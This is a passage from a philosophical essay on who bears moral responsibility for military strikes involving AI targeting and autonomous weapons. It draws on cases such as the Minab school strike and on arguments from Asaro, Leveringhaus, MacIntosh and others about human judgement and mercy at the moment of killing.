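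Politicians have taken responsibility in this way before. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although few people thought he had personally caused the invasion. The proposal also contains a useful veto, because the weapon should not be used if nobody of standing will sign. A defence minister who would lose office over one wrongly chosen target would probably ask more questions about the software.

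Accepting blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If a general signs for a weapon and later goes to prison for an error that no amount of care could have prevented, the state has punished someone who did nothing wrong, and the people who did make mistakes can let the general take the blame. If the general only loses a title, the families of the dead may think the penalty absurdly light. The proposal therefore works best as a rule about holding office. A state can reasonably require a senior official to resign without proving fault, but criminal punishment needs proof.

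Political responsibility is also unreliable, because a promise to accept it matters only if someone can enforce it. An officeholder who controls the investigation into the weapon's errors can delay being held to account for as long as they hold office.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard are more sceptical of the same idea in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems—a Moral Gambit* (2022). They want moral responsibility to be "meaningful", so that others attribute it to a person fairly and the person accepts it as a judgement of their own character. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable, so anyone who accepts this responsibility for deploying one is gambling that a bad outcome won't happen and agreeing to take the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think this gamble is permissible only for systems that don't kill.

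Their deeper objection, beyond the worry about punishing innocent generals, is that the commander risks a reputation, while the truck driver risks a life and never agreed to do so. Accepting blame afterwards can't make it right to have imposed that risk on the driver.

Taddeo and Blanchard's opponents can answer that every weapon is a gamble to some degree, including artillery and the homing torpedo in Baker's example. Taddeo and Blanchard then need to show why the uncertainty about autonomous weapons is worse in kind. Their best argument is that a crew can measure a shell's scatter, whereas the failure rate of recognition software in an unfamiliar town may be unknown. If so, their conclusion depends on how well engineers can measure a system's errors where it will be used, and the line between lethal and non-lethal systems isn't quite the right one. By that standard, an anti-radar weapon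 over open sea could be acceptable, but a drone hunting armed men in a town would not be, and a non-lethal system that cuts off a hospital's electricity might not be either.

### Blame that belongs to the rules

All these proposals assign responsibility to individuals. In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), the American political scientist Neta Crawford argues that this is the wrong place to start for most foreseeable civilian deaths. She separates genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", deaths that follow predictably from a force's rules of engagement, weapons and tactics. If an army lets soldiers fire on cars that don't stop at a checkpoint, some families will die because the driver didn't understand the signal. The army can't know which families, but it can predict that there will be some, and it can change the rule. Crawford therefore places the main moral responsibility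 on the military as an organisation, and further responsibility on the political leaders and citizens who oversee it. Soldiers still bear some responsibility, though much less than the usual talk of a few "bad apples" suggests.

The best support for assigning some responsibility to the people who write the rules comes from Afghanistan. Coalition forces harmed fewer civilians after commanders began changing their guidance in 2009. The soldiers were much the same sort of people before and after, so whoever wrote the guidance had a good deal of control over the deaths. Control is one of the conditions for blame. The Israeli order of October 2023 also supports this view, since the officers who used its allowance of civilian deaths hadn't set it.

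Critics of collective blame reply that an institution can't feel guilt or go to prison, and that when everyone is responsible, people tend to act as if no one were. That is a fair warning, but blaming an institution doesn't excuse the individuals in it. A general who sets a reckless limit is personally at fault, and so is an officer who uses it without thinking. Crawford's argument mostly changes the order in which investigators should ask questions, starting with who wrote the rule and then who followed it badly.

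### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to a complex system often protects it by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by giving way in a crash. One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was shut. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Early accounts put heavy weight on the operators' errors.

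Someone who presses a release switch on a computer's cue is an obvious candidate for this role. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for sane, well-meaning soldiers whose part in a decision has shrunk so far that they no longer understand or direct it. In her view they aren't responsible.

Pre-approved strikes complicate Elish's account, because the person nearest the trigger can easily say they hit the target they were given. The crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade hit the coordinates it had. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six others, including managers, so the blame fell mostly on the individuals who had handled that one file. Whether or not they deserved it, disciplining them didn't correct other outdated records, and 27 years after the bombing another out-of-date record preceded the strike on the Minab school.

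Sometimes no one is held responsible. In August 2021 an improvised American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. That December the Pentagon decided to punish no one because it had concluded that procedures had broken down without negligence or misconduct. Crawford might accept much of that finding but reject the decision to punish no one, because somebody is in charge of the procedures.

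### How responsible people feel

Feeling responsible while acting is different from deserving blame, and it matters because people who feel responsible probably take more care. Emilie Caspar, a Belgian neuroscientist, has tested how orders affect that feeling.

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar and colleagues put women in pairs. One could press a key that earned her five pence at the other's expense, and for some pairs the key also gave the other woman a painful but bearable electric shock. In some rounds the experimenter looked away and let her choose, and in others stood beside her and told her which key to press. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each press, and she estimated the delay. Her estimate is an indirect measure of her sense of agency, since people generally perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they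 act voluntarily than when someone else moves their hand.

When the women followed orders, they judged the gap to be tens of milliseconds longer, as if the movement were less their own. In a further experiment, scalp electrodes also recorded a weaker brain response to the tone after an ordered press. Both effects appeared even when the key did no harm, so they seemed to come from the order rather than the shock.

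Advance approval raises the same question about the people who give orders. *Only Giving Orders?* (2018), by Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard, found a weaker sense of agency in people who ordered a shock than in people who pressed the key themselves. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), by Caspar and another team, found that brain regions linked to empathy responded less to a shock when participants had ordered it or passed on the order than when they had delivered it themselves. Commanders and intermediaries hardly differed, and the sense of agency did not depend on whether a person or a robot carried out the order.

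If this holds outside the laboratory, a long chain of approval could leave everyone in it with little sense of having done anything. The planner passes on a recommendation, the commander gives an order, and the operator follows it. Caspar and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020), which compared Belgian soldiers and cadets of different ranks and experience. Strict hierarchy seemed to weaken people's sense of agency even when they chose freely, but trained officers showed a stronger one. The study can't show that training caused the difference, because people who become officers may have differed before it.

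These experiments are weak evidence about war. Each had at most dozens of volunteers per group, the shocks were brief, and a judgement about milliseconds is quite different from a sense of guilt. A commander who spends a month preparing a strike may also feel more attached to the result than a student with five pence at stake. Devitt similarly argues that a gardener feels responsible in autumn for what they planted in spring. But the health professionals in van der Waa's triage experiment felt less responsible when the consequences came late. The important difference may be that the gardener sees the garden every day in between. If so, a force that wants the people who approve strikes to feel responsible should make them watch the footage afterwards.

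### Nobody named for Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school is a hard test for all these ideas, because many people had some part in it over many years.

| People | What they probably knew | What they could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 | The building no longer looked like part of the base | Recorded it, as they did, or pressed the matter further |
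| Later reviewers of the file | The old label, and perhaps newer images | Checked a different source |
| Officials in charge of the databases | Notes in one system didn't reach another | Connected them, given money and time |
| Senior officers who added the targets | Much of the intelligence was years old | Held back the entries in towns |
| Those who launched the missile | Little beyond the coordinates | Almost nothing |

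The senior officers come closest to meeting every condition. If CNN's sources are right, they had a warning and the authority to act on it, and they were rushed but not coerced, unless someone above them ordered them to skip the check. They resemble Holly Smith's doctor, who didn't open the journal, except that they reportedly had the message in front of them. Human Rights Watch drew a similar conclusion from the preliminary findings in March, when its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

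The inquiry into the Iranian school strike was broad enough to establish who was responsible. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. In May the head of Central Command told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a US official told Cohen that it was delayed because investigators needed to look further. Officials had not named the general who led it.

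Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October that gives a different explanation. According to Bloomberg, advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. A month after the elections, the Pentagon still hasn't publicly named or punished anyone for the strike.

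According to the same account, the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. The overreliance finding goes beyond the earlier reporting, which attributed the error to people alone, but it doesn't specify what the software did. The software could also serve as a new kind of crumple zone, because nobody can court-martial a program and no one's career ends if the blame settles there. If the finding is overreliance, the useful question is who decided how far to rely on the software and how few people would check its output.

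Outside bodies have blamed the United States. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission examined same-day strikes on Minab and the town of Lamerd, and counted at least 178 civilians killed. Of those, 22 died at Lamerd, leaving 156 at the Minab school, which matches the local prosecutor's final count. The experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, a stray missile can't explain the deaths at the school, and responsibility shifts from the launch crew towards whoever chose and approved the target.

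Crust News reports that the experts thought the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". That matters because carelessness alone doesn't normally make someone a war criminal, so a prosecutor would need to show that a particular person knew of the danger and went ahead. The mission's findings aren't binding, and the State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. AP reports that the mission had asked the US government in June for information and meetings but got no answer.

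Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, and it mentions that the missile hit the school after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements. Crawford's approach would favour pursuing him as the official who sets the rules, and Champagne and Tonkens would favour pursuing him as the holder of the office. The resolution is only partly convincing about the cause of the strike, because the wrong label long predated Hegseth. He is more clearly responsible for what he controlled, including the staff cuts, the pressure for speed and now the release of the report.

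President Trump has said that nobody did it on purpose. That is probably true, but people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend, as drunk drivers are. The report should show whether the investigators identified the officers who set the warnings aside. Until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether those officers are still approving targets.

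## Is something lost if nobody deliberates at the moment of killing?

Suppose a strike approved days earlier goes well. The target file is up to date, the weapon kills one enemy soldier and nobody else, the law allowed the decision to be made early, and a named general has accepted responsibility for the result. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object if nobody was thinking about the soldier when he died. Others reply that a commander who has thought carefully in advance often does better not to reconsider.

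The objectors mostly write about autonomous weapons, because these can kill without anyone deliberating at the time. Their arguments also bear on strikes that people carry out under an earlier approval.

### A decision about each death

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives the strictest requirement. He is a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. His argument runs roughly like this:

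1. The rules on whom soldiers may kill need interpretation. Whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, for example, depends on that person's intentions and on the tactical situation.
2. Someone whose life is at stake is owed a process like a defendant's, in which somebody asks whether the rule really fits the case.
3. Only people can conduct that process, because human judgement is part of what makes a decision just. A more accurate machine wouldn't change this.
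4. An officer may hand the authority to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for using it, and a machine can't.
5. So nobody may use lethal force without an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake, every time.

Asaro adds that the person deciding must have time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must answer for the decision. In his view, someone who quickly confirms names from a list may be no better than an automaton. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name would not meet these requirements. If a machine can tell soldiers from civilians better than people can, Asaro wants it to advise the people who decide.

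The weakest premise is probably the comparison with a defendant. Unlike a defendant, a sleeping soldier can't answer a charge or appeal, and the law doesn't require his enemy to ask whether he deserves to die. Asaro could reply that the soldier is still owed, at a minimum, a person who considers his death before causing it.

That reply is plausible, but it doesn't require the consideration to happen at the moment of the strike. Analysts who spend months on one named man have considered his death more fully than any pilot could. People also usually lack the time that Asaro demands just before they fire. His argument is therefore strong against approving a category of targets, where nobody has considered the person who dies, and much weaker against careful approval of an individual.

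### Soldiers who held their fire

Other writers care less about deliberation than about the chance that someone will refuse to kill. Their examples mostly come from the American political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) collects cases of soldiers who wouldn't shoot a defenceless enemy.

George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

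Two of the other soldiers, both in the First World War, tried to hand the decision to someone else. Through a telescopic sight, the British officer Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had a clear shot at an Austrian lighting a cigarette. He offered the rifle to the corporal beside him, who also refused to shoot.

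Walzer notes that the rules of war allowed all these men to fire, but he thinks their refusals show what it means to recognise that an enemy has a right to life.

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, built an argument on this power to refuse. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) he located the wrong of autonomous weapons in the replacement of human agency with artificial agency. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, restates the argument and answers some of its critics. Its steps are roughly these:

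1. People can refuse an order to kill, and soldiers have often done so.
2. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, so pity or mercy can be a good reason to spare someone who has no right to be spared.
3. A weapon that picks its own targets after launch will kill whomever it picks, and nobody can revise the decision.
4. A force that uses such weapons therefore loses something valuable and needs a strong reason for doing so.

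Leveringhaus's conclusion is modest. He thinks killing an enemy soldier this way doesn't violate the soldier's rights, so a large saving of lives could justify the weapon. He also rejects the popular claim that death by machine is an affront to human dignity. A mortar crew doesn't choose which soldier its shell will kill either, and hardly anyone thinks the crew has violated the dead man's dignity.

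### A permission that nobody has to use

Two Israeli law professors connect the power to refuse with the law itself. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of war as well as people do, or better. They still object, on these grounds:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets, but it never requires them.
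2. Soldiers can therefore spare an enemy out of compassion, on principle, or on a whim they couldn't explain.
3. That choice is part of human dignity, both for the soldier who makes it and for the enemy, who can hope that his fate isn't settled.
4. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever it has permission to attack, so the hope disappears.
5. Using one is therefore wrong unless it reduces harm enough to make up for the loss.

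They accept that a machine able to copy human restraint would weaken the argument, but add that its acts of mercy would also be scripted. They know of few signs that any state plans to build such a machine.

The first premise is correct as a statement about the law of war, but a soldier also has orders. A soldier told "You may attack any launcher in the valley" can still choose not to attack, whereas "Destroy the launcher" creates a duty, and most armies can punish someone who refuses a lawful order. For strikes that people carry out, much of what Shany and Shereshevsky value therefore depends on whether the commander has given permission or an instruction. Commanders can easily preserve the soldier's choice by wording advance approvals as permissions wherever they can accept a refusal.

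The fourth premise is weaker. A commander can program a weapon to ignore anyone moving away from the fighting, and can also decide not to launch it. The result also isn't fixed in advance in any ordinary sense, since the commander often can't predict which tank the weapon will find. But it is no longer possible for someone to look at a particular enemy and change their mind.

Shany and Shereshevsky think a formal power to choose is enough. Their argument doesn't apply to programs that only recommend targets, because an officer who nearly always defers to the software can still say no. Asaro's argument does apply, because he thinks the deciding officer needs time and information. His view is more convincing here. A hurried officer who approves every name gives a target very little hope of being spared, and an officer who only ever sees a name and a score sees nothing that would prompt a refusal.

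### How much mercy is worth

All four objectors mentioned so far must address the possibility that machines will make fewer mistakes. Asaro would still keep the decision with a person. Leveringhaus, Shany and Shereshevsky would let a large enough gain in accuracy outweigh the loss, which raises the question of how large it must be.

Suppose a force meets 1,000 enemy fighters whom it may lawfully kill, and 1,000 civilians. Soldiers would spare 3 percent of the fighters out of mercy and wrongly kill 2 percent of the civilians. An autonomous weapon would spare none of the fighters and wrongly kill 0.5 percent of the civilians.

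| | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 970 | 20 | 990 |
| Autonomous weapon | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |

The weapon saves 15 civilians and kills 30 more fighters. Most people who accept the rules of war probably value one civilian's life above two fighters' lives, and anyone who does will prefer the weapon. If soldiers spared 20 percent of the fighters, choosing the weapon would mean accepting more than 13 extra dead fighters for each civilian saved, which is a much harder choice.

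Nobody has good figures for any of these rates. The comparison also leaves out that some spared fighters go on to kill people, and that others would have surrendered a week later.

### Killing people nobody can see

Armies accepted killing at a distance long ago. An artillery crew aims at a grid reference, and often nobody learns which soldiers died there or what they were doing. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, therefore ask whether the moral objections to killing by machine differ from the objections to long-range weapons that people guide. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats artificial intelligence as the latest in a long line of developments that includes artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles. In its view, AI speeds up the separation of those who use force from those who suffer it but does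 not change the moral rules.

Leveringhaus discusses the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet in 1999 and never saw the people below. He argues that each pilot still had to decide whether to release the bombs, whereas nobody decides anything after an autonomous weapon is launched. He accepts the awkward consequence that many ordinary weapons are more troubling than people assume.

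His answer is right about the pilot's power to refuse, but Walzer's soldiers could also see their targets, as Orwell saw the man holding up his trousers. An artillery crew can refuse a fire mission, and sometimes a crew will, but it cannot see a man in a bath and hesitate. In this respect a drone operator watching live video is closer to Orwell than a gunner is, although the operator may be thousands of kilometres further from the target.

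The objection that nobody sees the person who dies applies to most artillery too, and few of the people who raise it want to ban artillery. The objection that nobody could have stopped the killing at the last moment also applies to artillery, though a shell in flight can't be stopped for half a minute and a searching weapon can't be stopped for hours. That difference is large enough to matter, but it is one of degree.

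### Ulysses at the mast

The case against leaving judgement to the moment of killing starts from the fact that soldiers in war can be afraid, tired or angry over a friend's death. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that machines feel none of this. A machine that doesn't fear for its survival can also hold fire when in doubt, where a soldier might reasonably shoot first. A soldier can get part of the same benefit by deciding before the fight and sticking to the decision.

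Philosophers often illustrate this with a story from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. When he hears the Sirens he begs, and the crew follow his orders.

Ulysses's plan depends on conditions that a commander may lack. Ulysses knows exactly what will tempt him and roughly when it will end. He ties up only himself, and his crew can still see and steer, so if the ship were about to hit a rock they could change course or cut him loose. Once a commander launches a weapon that nobody can recall, no one can step in as the crew could.

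Duncan MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, defends launching such weapons anyway. MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, thinks that what matters is whether the right thing happens, and that a human hand on the controls has no value of its own. His main argument goes like this:

1. A commander with good aims can sometimes expect to understand the situation best at launch.
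2. Later moments may bring confusion, and temptations that the commander already judges it would be wrong to give in to.
3. If so, a habit of reconsidering will on average make the results worse.
4. The commander should then launch the weapon and leave it alone.

MacIntosh distinguishes revisiting a decision from reversing it, and facts from feelings. A commander who learns that many more people will die than predicted has a reason to think again. Compassion that the commander expected to feel gives no such reason, because the commander already took it into account when making the decision.

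He gives further reasons for putting a weapon out of its owner's reach. A radio link that lets the owner recall it may also let an enemy take it over. Killing can also damage the person who does it, so a machine that does a necessary killing spares someone's conscience. Distance alone doesn't fully protect the person who kills. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos 2020) cites a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate among troops returning from deployment was 10 to 18 percent.

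MacIntosh also argues that hope can add to a victim's suffering. A man who pleads with a human killer suffers the extra anguish of knowing that the killer could spare him and won't. MacIntosh thinks facing a machine may be more like facing an earthquake. Some people might well feel that way, but most would probably still prefer a human killer, because he could change his mind.

Critics question whether removing emotion removes the danger. *Crimes of Dispassion* links the loss of moral restraint to authorisation, routine and the dehumanising of victims, and warns that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. An officer who launches the same weapon every morning under the same approval may stop thinking about it without feeling angry. This is a weakness in the Ulysses argument, because a calm office protects people from panic but not from habit.

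The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises a different worry. Someone who finds that they can't go through with a killing may have learned something about it. MacIntosh, who discusses this at length, replies that experienced people already know how terrible killing is and can learn the rest afterwards from film and witnesses. That would help with the next decision, but it comes too late to save the person already killed.

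### Keeping a plan without closing it

MacIntosh cites another American philosopher, Michael Bratman, in support of sticking to a decision. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes an intention as part of a plan. Unlike a strong wish, an intention settles a question. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday stops asking whether to go and starts asking how to reach the airport. Other people plan around the decision, and reopening it every hour would waste scarce time and disrupt everyone's arrangements.

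Bratman therefore thinks it reasonable to keep a plan by default. Whether a person was right not to reconsider on one occasion depends on whether they have sensible habits about when to reconsider. Someone with good habits notices that the airline has gone bankrupt and reconsiders the plan.

He also warns against treating a decision as evidence for itself. If there was no good reason to fly to Boston, deciding to go doesn't create one. Likewise, an officer who approves a man's name on Monday hasn't added a reason to kill him on Tuesday.

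Bratman's account supports advance approval but does little to justify a weapon that nobody can recall. It lets a crew act on the commander's judgement without repeating it, provided that certain facts would make them stop. A commander who has launched an unrecallable weapon can no longer exercise any habits of reconsideration, good or bad. MacIntosh's argument about temptation has the same limit, because it gives a commander a reason to resist pity but not to give up the ability to respond to new facts. To justify giving that up, MacIntosh needs one of his other reasons, such as the enemy's ability to hijack the radio link.

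Even a good habit of reconsidering strikes, like any abort check, stops some sound ones. Reconsidering is still easily worthwhile when a mistake would kill a family and staff can attempt a sound strike again the next day.

### Three soldiers in the sights

Invented cases help to separate these positions.

A sniper watches an enemy soldier singing as he washes his shirt beside a rocket truck. The soldier is the only one left who can fire the rockets, and he has orders to fire them at a crowded town in ten minutes. The sniper feels sorry for him, but sparing him would be wrong because people in the town would die.

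A sniper has orders to shoot any enemy soldier at a river crossing until a ceasefire begins at noon. At 11:50 the sniper sees an enemy soldier swimming there who has left his rifle on the far bank. On the usual reading of the law the swimmer is still a lawful target, but his death would achieve nothing. Sparing him would be right but would break the order.

Something close to this happened on 11 November 1918, when the American soldier Henry Gunther charged a German position a minute before the armistice took effect. According to American accounts, the Germans tried to wave him back before they shot him.

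A commander approves a strike on a bomb maker on Monday. On Thursday the drone operator learns that the bomb maker agreed that morning to surrender and to show where his bombs are buried.

| | Weapon that nobody can recall | Person who reopens the plan only for new facts | Person free to refuse for any reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The singer | Kills him, rightly | Kills him, rightly | May wrongly spare him |
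| The swimmer | Kills him, wrongly | Probably kills him, wrongly | May rightly spare him |
| The defector | Kills him, wrongly | Spares him, rightly | Spares him, rightly |

MacIntosh would also stop the strike on the defector if he could, so that case isn't really in dispute. A weapon that nobody can recall fails here for the same reason it fails with any outdated approval.

The swimmer is a harder case for people who want to settle everything in advance, because nobody can list every situation in which killing a lawful target is pointless. MacIntosh could answer that the commander should have foreseen this one and ended the permission at dawn, but that would not help in situations nobody foresaw. Pity may make the sniper notice that killing the swimmer is pointless. In such cases feeling is part of seeing the facts properly, which makes it hard to draw MacIntosh's line between feeling and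 seeing the facts.

The singer's case is difficult for those who value the ability to refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky might say that the sniper's freedom had value even though he used it badly, but that would not console the people of the town.

An army could reduce the conflict by letting a soldier who won't fire pass the decision to somebody else, adopting as a policy what Graves and Lussu did on impulse. Suppose each soldier would wrongly spare the singer one time in ten and rightly spare the swimmer six times in ten, and that the two decide independently. The singer then escapes one time in a hundred. The swimmer survives 36 times in a hundred, down from 60 but still far more often than with a weapon that always fires. Two soldiers in the same trench wouldn't decide independently, because the second knows that the first has refused. That may have made it easier for Lussu's corporal to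 refuse too.
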